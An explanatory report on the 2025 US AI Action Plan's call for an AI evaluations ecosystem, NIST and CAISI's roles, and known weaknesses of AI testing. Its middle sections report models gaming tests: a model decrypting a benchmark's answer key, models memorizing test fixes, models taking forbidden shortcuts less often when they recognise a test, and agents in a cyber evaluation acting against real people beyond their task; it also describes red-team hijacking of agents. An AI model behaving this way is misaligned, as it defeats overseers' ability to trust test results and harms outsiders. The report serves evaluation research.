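# Building a federal AI evaluations ecosystem under the 2025 US AI Action Plan

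## What the plan asked for and who was to do it

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which lists what the Trump administration wanted federal agencies to do about artificial intelligence. President Trump had called for the plan that January in an executive order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order gave his advisers 180 days to produce it, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office, led the drafting. The plan drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper for a congressional hearing.

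The AI Action Plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The government's summary page, *America's AI Action Plan*, lists "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" as the eleventh of fifteen chapters in the innovation pillar. The chapter contains a few sentences of reasoning and five recommended actions. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. The "ecosystem" is everything such tests depend on, from written methods to places where researchers can try a system out. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the chapter on the day it appeared and suggested that the government might need such an ecosystem because the science of evaluating AI capabilities was "still in its infancy".

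### What an AI evaluation is

Suppose a benefits agency wants to know whether a chatbot can answer the public's questions about who qualifies for a payment. Its staff write 200 questions and record the right answer to each. They ask the chatbot each question and award a point for every reply that matches the recorded answer. The chatbot earns 164 points, a score of 82%. The question set, the scoring rule and the score together make up a complete evaluation.

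The 82% depends on choices that the number does not show. If the staff had let the chatbot search the agency's handbook, or had given it three tries at each question, the score might have been 90%. If they had taken points off for confident wrong answers, it might have been 70%. Anyone using the result therefore needs to know which questions the staff asked, how they marked the replies, which version of the chatbot they tested and what help it had. Even then, the score covers only written questions and does not measure whether people who rely on the chatbot go on to file correct claims. Testers have developed several kinds of evaluation, partly because each leaves a gap of this sort.

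A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The 200 questions become a benchmark once the agency runs them on five rival chatbots. Benchmarks are inexpensive to repeat, and computers can do most of the marking. In a March 2026 briefing to its advisory committee, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) listed automated tests of software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics among those its staff run on AI models.

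In a *red-team test*, testers play the attacker and try to make the system misbehave. NIST staff built a copy of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and tried to hijack AI agents working in it. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as sending email, as well as answering questions.) The staff later automated the attacks with an evolutionary search, which keeps the attempts that work best, varies them and tries again. They measure how much of this effort it takes to break a given model. This approach addresses a problem NIST raised in the same briefing, that a model tested on a benchmark's fixed list of known attacks often looks more secure than it is against an attacker who adapts.

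An *uplift study* measures how much an AI system changes people's performance on a task. One group does the task with the system, a comparable group does it without, and the difference between their results is the uplift. If caseworkers with the chatbot decide 70 cases in 100 correctly and caseworkers without it decide 60, the uplift is ten percentage points. Researchers use the same design to learn whether a model gives novices real help with dangerous tasks, such as cyberattacks. Official guidance on the method is recent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft for public comment on 24 November 2026.

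A *field trial* tests the system in real or realistic work. The benefits agency might run its chatbot in one regional office for three months and count errors, complaints and the hours staff save. These trials are slow and expensive, but they reveal problems that no question set covers, such as employees who stop checking the chatbot's replies after the first week.

### The five actions

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the chapter's wording. The five tasks went to different bodies.

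The first action is for NIST, "including CAISI", to publish guidelines and resources that help federal agencies evaluate AI systems themselves. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small unit inside NIST. Agencies would test systems against their own missions and operations, so a hospital network and a tax office would look for different things. They would also test "for compliance with existing law", which could mean that an agency checks whether its own use of AI is lawful, or that a regulator checks the AI products of the companies it oversees. On either reading, NIST supplies the method and the agency does the testing. The wording does not make NIST a certifier that passes or fails products for the rest of the government.

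The second action is to support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models. NIST, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and "other Federal science agencies" share the lead. This is the broadest of the five actions and the hardest to call finished, because it has no specified product and almost any research on testing would count towards it. In its March 2026 briefing, NIST listed varied work under it, including the hijacking tests, a study of AI agents that cheat on evaluations, and programmes on generated text, images and video.

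CAISI alone is responsible for the third action, which is to hold meetings at least twice a year where federal agencies and the research community share what they have learned about building evaluations. No other action in the chapter includes a number. The text lists agencies and researchers as participants but does not mention AI companies.

The fourth action is to invest, through the Department of Energy and NSF, in testbeds where people can try AI systems under controlled or realistic conditions. The AI Action Plan describes "secure, real-world settings" across many parts of the economy, such as agriculture, transportation and healthcare delivery. The testbeds are meant to help researchers build prototypes and bring them to market, which goes well beyond measurement.

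The plan assigns the testbeds to the Department of Energy and NSF, though people often credit them to NIST. The House Science Committee summarised the whole chapter in one sentence, as a recommendation that NIST, CAISI, NSF and the Department of Energy build an evaluations ecosystem, so a reader could fairly conclude that all four share every task. Another chapter adds to the confusion by recommending "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can try out AI tools quickly while sharing their results. The Commerce Department has a supporting role in those through NIST's evaluation work, but the testbed action mentions neither NIST nor Commerce. NIST evidently reads it the same way, since its staff's list of the parts of the plan that fall to the institute includes the other four evaluation actions but not the testbeds. The choice of Energy and NSF also makes practical sense. The Department of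 Energy oversees the national laboratories and runs three of the world's fastest supercomputers, and NSF mainly funds research at universities and elsewhere.

The fifth action is for the Commerce Department to convene the NIST AI Consortium, through which outside organisations work with NIST. Its members are to establish new measurement science together and use it to find techniques and metrics that are "proven, scalable, and interoperable". This means the methods should have a track record, still work when the number of tests grows, and give results that one laboratory can pass to another. Although the consortium bears NIST's name, the plan gives the lead to Commerce, NIST's parent department.

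These five do not cover all the AI testing in the plan. Other chapters recommend that CAISI evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, that it examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party positions, and that NIST measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. CAISI tests individual models mainly under those chapters, while the evaluations chapter is about giving everybody else the means to test.

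### What the plan left out

The AI Action Plan is a statement of policy. Congress did not vote on it, and it is not an executive order, though the president signed three orders on AI the same day. Bullock said the plan's value would depend on later orders and on what agencies did. The plan's evaluations chapter attaches no consequence to any result, but under one of the three orders, test results can affect a sale. That order directs agency heads to buy only large language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and it lets developers comply by releasing certain information about a model, such as its evaluations.

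The plan also sets no deadlines. It calls for CAISI to hold meetings "at least twice per year" but gives no date for the first. It gives no dates for the guidelines, the research, the testbeds or the consortium either, although the order behind the plan gave its drafters a 180-day deadline.

The chapter also provides no funding. The testbed action uses the word "invest" without giving a sum, and the White House could not have funded it alone because Congress decides what agencies may spend. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which reviews progress up to 27 August 2026, notes generally that Congress can provide lasting authority and appropriations where executive action falls short.

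The plan's chapter on evaluations assigns tasks only to the government, and the AGORA archive entry classifies the plan as a whole as applying mainly to the government. Developers do not have to submit models for testing, use NIST's methods or publish scores. Those who let CAISI test their models do so by voluntary agreement.

Because these actions come with no dates, sums or obligations, it is hard to show that an agency has failed at one, and almost as hard to show that it has succeeded. NIST counts "over 90" recommendations in the plan, while the Wilson Center counts 103. The Wilson Center found that the administration had completed a public output for seven of the 103, partly carried out 54, and was working on nine. It could not verify progress on the other 33 from public records. It found the record strongest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and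 weaker where the department needed appropriations or sustained coordination. The guidelines belong in the easier group, and the meetings probably do too, but testbeds and a research field are harder because they need funding every year.

The chapter's opening sentences also suggest a use for evaluations that is not among its listed actions. The plan says that evaluations can help define and measure how reliable AI is in regulated industries, and that "over time" regulators "should explore" using them when they apply existing law to AI systems. For example, a bank regulator that already enforces a ban on discrimination in lending could give a lending model pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex, and treat any gap in approvals as evidence. This would require no new statute, which suits a plan whose first chapter is about removing regulation. But someone would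 have to decide how large a gap is unlawful and whose test counts, and the plan assigns that work to nobody. The word "explore" also commits regulators to very little. Still, this is the one place in the chapter where a test might eventually have legal force for a company, and the guidelines in the first action are the most likely source of a method for it.

### NIST, ITL and CAISI

NIST is the US Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. Its best-known AI work before the plan was the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Congress told NIST to write it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Two parts of NIST do most of its evaluation work. The Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) is a permanent NIST laboratory with its own AI measurement programmes. CAISI is newer and concentrates on the most advanced models.

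ITL and CAISI listed different priorities in NIST's March 2026 briefing. ITL's staff want to change how people measure the trustworthiness of AI systems and to give others the resources to make informed decisions about using AI. CAISI's priorities are more strategic, and include spreading American AI at home and abroad, tracking competition with China, and keeping American systems secure. Helping an ordinary civilian agency test a chatbot seems closer to ITL's priorities than to CAISI's, yet the evaluations chapter mentions CAISI twice and never mentions ITL.

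The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Leading developers voluntarily agreed at the time to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's guidelines for tests and transparency reports. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quoted him complaining of "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security" and promising that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

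Lutnick also gave the centre a new set of tasks, with testing still central. CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in the government for AI testing. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for backdoors in the adversaries' systems. It would also help write guidelines and voluntary standards, work with other agencies on evaluation methods, and argue abroad against foreign rules that Washington considered burdensome. Lutnick had assigned these tasks seven weeks before the plan came out. The plan then added a different kind of job, because its guidelines are for any agency testing for any purpose, while those in Lutnick's list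 concern the security of AI systems.

The second renaming came in autumn 2026 and was unrelated to evaluation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, throughout the executive branch. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that the order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, and exempts old rules, contracts and grants. The order also gave OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. By 12 October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) appeared, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The task list on its page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards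 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, matches the one from June 2025 with "SI" in place of "AI".

In the title of the November draft, "SI-driven uplift" means uplift from ordinary AI systems. "CAISI" and "CAISSI" are names for the same office. That office has $10 million a year and no permanent director, and its officials now report informally to the White House, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News.

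## What researchers say AI evaluation lacks

The AI Action Plan calls on agencies to support the science of measuring AI but does not list the problems to solve. Researchers and testing bodies say that many tests do not measure what their names suggest, that models have often seen the questions before, and that some tests have become too easy to separate good models from better ones. They also say that testers fail to draw out everything a model can do, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others untouched, and sometimes it makes another worse.

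### Construct validity

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability or risk its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for testing things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. AI researchers cannot observe "reasoning" or "safety" directly either. They must choose a task to stand in for the ability or risk and a rule for scoring the task, and either choice can be wrong.

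One example is GSM8K, a widely used set of short grade-school maths word problems that its makers present as a probe of reasoning. A model earns a point when its answer exactly matches the recorded one. But the score also depends on reading comprehension, arithmetic and memory. A model can reason well and still lose the point by misreading the story or miscalculating, and it can earn the point without reasoning if it remembers the problem.

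In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark makers deal with such problems. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189, and a language model cut these to 522 by screening out papers that were clearly off the subject. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each one's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

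Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in plain English. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most cases a reader could not tell whether a difference in scores was due to chance.

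Bean and colleagues also show how reusing existing material can distort a test. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from one will not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, even though every question is a fair maths question.

The review covers conference papers, so it can miss benchmarks that AI companies release themselves. Two experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This weakens figures that rest on judgement, such as the share of contested definitions, more than simple counts, such as the share of papers with a statistical test.

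*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) analyses models' scores on 56 AI benchmarks using two checks adapted from psychology. Convergent validity means that scores on tests of the same ability rise and fall together, and discriminant validity means that scores on tests of different abilities do not. If models' scores on a maths benchmark followed their reading scores more closely than their scores on other maths tests, the benchmark would probably be measuring reading.

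A benchmark's name gives a federal agency only weak evidence of what the benchmark tests. A model might earn a high score in "legal reasoning" by answering bar-exam questions, which have little to do with explaining to a member of the public why a payment stopped.

### Contamination and faulty answer keys

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, which inflates its score. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train on huge quantities of public text and most benchmarks are public. Bean and colleagues again cite GSM8K, where models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind written by researchers.

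The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software engineering. Each task gives a model a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source projects, and the code as it stood before the fix. The model writes a change, which must pass tests the model cannot see. OpenAI produced the "Verified" version in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 existing tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

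In February 2026 OpenAI gave up on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of its models, had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct work. One set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a model that fixed the problem under another name failed.
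- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description had not requested.
- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other faults.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If a model could pass none of them without inside knowledge, the highest score it could earn fairly would be roughly 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the faulty tasks were limiting the leading models' scores as much as the models' own lack of ability was.

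Faulty tests also reward contamination, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply details missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the setting from the project's history. OpenAI then used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

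OpenAI does not estimate how much memorization raised any model's score, and it competes with the other developers whose models it examined. But word-for-word fixes are hard to explain except by memorization, and OpenAI found the problem in its own model first. It now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same probing found fewer and milder cases.

Cleaning up the training data does not solve the problem for models that can search the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) discusses a test of how well models find obscure information online. Answers to the test have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and software forums, so a model can come across them by chance during the test. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 even worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

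The obvious defence is for benchmark makers to keep some questions secret, as Bean and colleagues recommend. But a private test with a bad answer key may go uncorrected for longer. Outsiders found the faults in SWE-bench's original tasks partly because anyone could read them.

### Saturation

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries (including the United States) and the European Union, published the guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The guide calls a benchmark "saturated" when performance no longer usefully separates the high-scoring models. If five chatbots all score between 96% and 98%, their ranking may depend on a few badly written questions.

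Saturation can be mistaken for a slowdown in AI. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, after much larger early gains, which could look as if coding models had stalled. OpenAI's audit suggested instead that the test had stopped measuring progress.

The problem is most serious when a tester wants to show that a model *cannot* do something, such as carry out a cyberattack. A low score on a suitable test supports that claim. Once models pass nearly everything, the test shows only that their ability exceeds its hardest question, not by how much. Someone then has to build a harder test while the models keep improving.

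A partial solution is to have a program generate new questions for each test, which also protects against contamination. This works for subjects where a program can both write the questions and check the answers, such as arithmetic or map navigation, but it is much less useful for judging legal advice. The international guide suggests that testers check a benchmark's difficulty before adopting it, since a test is uninformative if every model passes or every model fails.

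### Elicitation

Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, computing power and attempts that a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance. A tester who does too little of it underestimates what the model can do.

Suppose a model completes a cyberattack in 10% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure. A tester who allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will record a success about 65% of the time, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Both measurements are correct, but the single attempt is closer to what a customer would experience, while the ten attempts are closer to what a patient attacker could achieve.

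Published results show the same effect. In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI's counterpart, and the security firm Irregular reported that models succeeded more often at cyber tasks when testers gave them larger budgets, which mainly means letting them generate more text as they work. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the best results came from answers a model rarely produced. A tester who tried only once or twice would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do the tasks.

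The wording of prompts can also affect evaluation results. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish a test from real use, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. It found that a fixed set of prompts, which an earlier team had chosen because it suited one model, could understate other models' ability by up to 0.08. The gap between the best and worst models was only 0.13, so a careless choice of prompt could have rearranged much of the ranking.

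Testers can also take elicitation too far. If they keep adjusting the prompt until the score rises, they may end up with one that works only on those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It advises testers to divide their questions into three separate groups, with about two to five questions for seeing how the model behaves, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only.

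This conflicts with fair comparison. A single prompt for every model may happen to suit one of them, but if each model gets its own best prompt, the score also depends on the tester's skill and patience. Under the international guide, testers should always mark answers in the same way, but how far they standardise the prompts should depend on the purpose of the test. That seems right, though it means two competent laboratories can publish different scores for the same model and benchmark. Readers can make sense of the difference only if both laboratories describe their methods. The AI Security Institute has called for shared practices and common tools for elicitation, which do not yet exist across the field.

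### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Real users tend to write informally, respond to the model's answers and want something done. Test questions often look planned, and a model that has read a lot of both can learn to tell them apart.

To measure this, researchers show a model records of past conversations and ask whether each came from a test. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test conversation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 in 2025, and up to 0.95 for records of agents at work. Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI Security Institute, used 746 newer conversations in 2026 and got scores from 0.76 to 0.89. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable because the conversations and prompts differed.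 Within the 2026 study, the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. The finding came from a group called Neo Research, and the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). This matters for CAISI because the AI Action Plan also asks it to examine Chinese models.

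A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Li and colleagues collect some evidence from 2025 on how often models do. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in as many as a third of its runs in one set of tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Models that do not reason in writing hardly ever mention tests, whether or not they recognise them, so the absence of such a mention is weak evidence that a model did not recognise the test.

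Suppose the benefits agency's chatbot invents an eligibility rule in 2% of test conversations. To conclude that it will do so in 2% of real ones, the staff must assume that it behaves the same way in both. If the chatbot can distinguish test conversations from real ones, the staff need separate evidence for that assumption. Asking another thousand test questions would measure its behavior in tests more precisely but would not show how it behaves elsewhere.

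The evidence on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. A tester who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the shortcut rate almost fivefold. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

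Hsu and Arnesen (2026), both at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. On this account, a model may fail a safety test because it has guessed wrongly what the testers want.

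Other researchers doubt that the effect is large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. That may well hold for many models. But the direction of the results varies by model, so a tester cannot apply a standard correction.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of whether choices shaped by awareness of a test made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Anthropic used an AI judge to score evidence of the model's internal activity. The judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, against 32–36% for three earlier models. According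 to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, at least one outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

As one possible remedy, researchers have altered a model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's inner workings, which outside testers usually lack for commercial products. Li and colleagues make the more modest proposal of publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is.

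### What evaluators want first, and where they disagree

By October 2026, the bodies that run these tests were also worried about how AI risks are managed. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that progress had outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks were now appearing while developers were still building a model. If so, an evaluation shortly before release comes too late for some of those risks. The institute wants to work with industry on technical practices that could later inform formal standards, but says it is not seeking to make them compulsory.

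The AI Security Institute's other pressing concern was the safety of testing itself. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest cyber tests and, by 1 October, had tightened internet controls, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design. Cutting an agent off from the internet makes testing safer but less realistic. The test gives less evidence of what the agent could do with a connection, and the missing connection may reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

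Members of the international network agree on many points, including that testers should state a test's purpose beforehand and explain their methods afterwards. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists how to test a whole AI *system*, meaning a model together with its tools, instructions and safeguards, as an open question, even though agencies buy and use whole systems. Members are also still deciding what to do first when money is short. France's institute advises testers to begin by asking what decision a result could change, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible while withholding sensitive material, such as test data on chemical weapons.

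Researchers disagree most sharply over how much weight to give benchmarks, and this is also the disagreement that matters most for a standards agency like NIST. The practical case for standardising benchmarks is that without common tests, nobody can compare one laboratory's results with another's. The international network began with automated tests partly because new evaluators will probably run those first. Some evaluators prefer to start from a "risk model", an explicit account of how an ability could lead to harm, and design tests around it. Others in the network's discussions replied that many useful evaluations, including public benchmarks, do not measure risk.

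Benchmarks also tend to become less useful the more they are used. Bean and colleagues note that once a benchmark becomes popular, developers select techniques that suit it, even if no questions leak. Official endorsement would speed that up. The international guide adds that automatic marking can lead testers to measure abilities that a machine can easily score instead of the ones they care about. OpenAI favours private tests written by experts and marked by trained reviewers, which are expensive and hard for outsiders to repeat. It does not consider fixed tests sufficient, however. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats them as one of three methods, along with monitoring and adversarial auditing, and describes where each falls short.

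I think this evidence better supports standardising how people build, run and report tests, and treating any particular set of questions as temporary. A checklist like the one Bean and colleagues provide remains useful after a model memorises a benchmark. Common question sets would still be useful for comparing models over short periods, provided there is money to replace them.

The complaints come down to eight needs:

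1. **Validity:** evidence that a test measures the ability or risk its makers say it measures.
2. **Clean questions and sound answer keys:** test material that models have not seen, with marking that accepts every correct answer.
3. **Headroom:** tests hard enough to separate the best models, and a way to replace them as models improve.
4. **Documented elicitation:** enough effort to show what a model can do, with a record of the prompts, tools and attempts.
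5. **Results that carry over to real use:** checks on whether a model recognises a test and behaves differently in it.
6. **Stated uncertainty:** scores that come with an estimate of how much they could vary by chance.
7. **Tests of whole systems in secure settings:** realistic trials of agents and products that cannot harm outsiders.
8. **Access and independence:** evaluators who can examine a model closely and report what they find.

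## NIST's draft guide to benchmark testing

NIST's draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) is the closest thing to the agency guidelines that the AI Action Plan requested. CAISI released it on 30 January 2026, six months after the plan, and invited comments until 31 March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary.

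The draft covers only automatically scored benchmark tests of language models and of agents built on them. The scorer may be a simple program that compares answers with a key, or another language model that follows written instructions. CAISI divides its advice into nine practices, in roughly the order a tester would need them.

| Practice | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Define evaluation objectives | Collecting a score first and deciding afterwards what it means |
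| 1.2 Select benchmarks that meet the objectives | Relying on a test of something else, or one that models have already seen |
| 2.1 Design the evaluation protocol | Comparing scores that come from different conditions |
| 2.2 Write the evaluation code | Letting unnoticed quirks of the software change the score |
| 2.3 Run the evaluation and track results | Losing the record of which model and settings produced a result |
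| 2.4 Debug the evaluation | Counting broken tasks, bad marking or cheating as performance |
| 3.1 Analyse results statistically | Mistaking chance for a real difference |
| 3.2 Share evaluation details and data | Publishing a score that nobody can check |
| 3.3 Report qualified claims | Claiming more than the test showed |

### Objectives and benchmarks

Suppose an office in the benefits agency wants a model to summarise claims. Each claim file contains about 60 pages of forms, wage records and medical letters, and a caseworker has to read all of it before making a decision. The office is considering two models, either of which would produce a one-page summary.

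Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, reports that CAISI wants evaluators to start by documenting how they will use the result and what ability they are assessing. The office will use the result to pick a model and decide whether to try it in one regional office. It defines the ability as writing a summary that includes every fact in the file that affects eligibility and nothing that the file does not support. A broader definition, such as "understanding benefit claims", would be too vague to score and would leave the test's construct validity in doubt, which NIST elsewhere calls critical to check.

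That definition combines two abilities, leaving little out and inventing little, and a single score would hide the difference between them. A model could do well on the first by copying out most of the file, or on the second by writing only three cautious sentences. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that builds on NIST's draft, recommends measuring such components separately. NIST makes a similar separation in a tool for checking how AI agents use their sources, which checks separately whether the source supports the claim, whether the text captures the source's full message, and whether the source is strong enough for the claim.

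The office also has to choose between measuring typical behaviour and measuring the worst case. According to Practice 1.1, as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". CAISI classes this as an emerging practice. Measuring the worst case suits the office, because a summary that leaves out a cancer diagnosis does far more harm than one that leaves out a former address. But a general guide can't specify how many missing addresses are as bad as one missing diagnosis, or whether an invented fact is worse than an omitted one. Somebody who knows the benefit rules has to set those weights before the test begins.

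Under Practice 1.2, which covers finding a suitable benchmark, evaluators should document what each candidate measures and whether it matches the goal directly or is only a proxy. If the best public candidate tests models on summarising news articles, it is a proxy, and probably a poor one, because reporters usually put the most important facts at the top, while the fact that decides a claim may be in a doctor's letter on page 41. The same practice also covers the risk that a public benchmark may be in the models' training data.

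The office could use its own records instead. Staff would take 300 closed claims, remove the names, and list about ten facts that a summary of each claim must include. No developer has trained on these files, and they closely resemble the real work. But the office would then be writing a benchmark, and practice 1.2 is mainly advice on selecting one. Staff would still have to decide which claims are representative, who writes the lists, and what to do when two caseworkers disagree about a fact.

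According to Smith, CAISI says in the draft that automated benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well for evaluations that are subjective, change often or have a person in the loop. Judging a claims summary is partly subjective, and a caseworker reads the summary before anything happens. The list of facts makes the task verifiable, but checking a summary against it doesn't show whether the summary is clear or puts the important points first. An office that follows the draft carefully should therefore conclude that the benchmark can rule out a bad model but cannot establish that a good one will help caseworkers make better decisions.

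### Running the test

The evaluation protocol is the full set of procedures that produce a score, including the prompt, the model's settings and the marking rules. Recording all of it is important because small differences can change the score substantially. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* notes that there are more than two dozen "harnesses", or programs that run a model on a benchmark and grade it. Scores on nominally the same evaluation can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. Researchers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, once found conflicting results for the same model on the same well-known benchmark and, after a long investigation, traced the conflict to different harnesses.

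CAISI offers four principles for designing a protocol. Each gives the benefits office some help:

- **Comparability.** Both models get the same 300 files, the same one-page limit and the same marking.
- **External validity.** The test should resemble real use, so the office includes crooked scans and faxed letters instead of clean typed text.
- **Cost control.** A model that generates more reasoning before it answers may score higher and cost more. The office should test each model at a setting it can afford to use every day.
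- **Performance optimisation.** This is the draft's term for elicitation. The office tries several prompts before the scored test, so that it does not reject a good model because of a bad instruction.

The principles can conflict. Real files make the test more realistic but also longer and more expensive, and extra work on prompts may help one model more than the other. The office has to choose, and the draft adds a requirement to record the choice.

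Smith reports that CAISI treats internet access as an especially consequential decision, because a model that can search may find the test answers online. The decision is simple for a summariser, which needs only the file, so the office turns access off. It would be harder for a chatbot that has to look up current payment rates, because turning off access would also disable part of the product.

The list of settings is longer for agents. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praises the draft for covering scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it), limits on tokens, time and cost, and rules for when an open-ended task should stop. Two agents built on the same model can get quite different scores if one has an hour to work and the other has five minutes.

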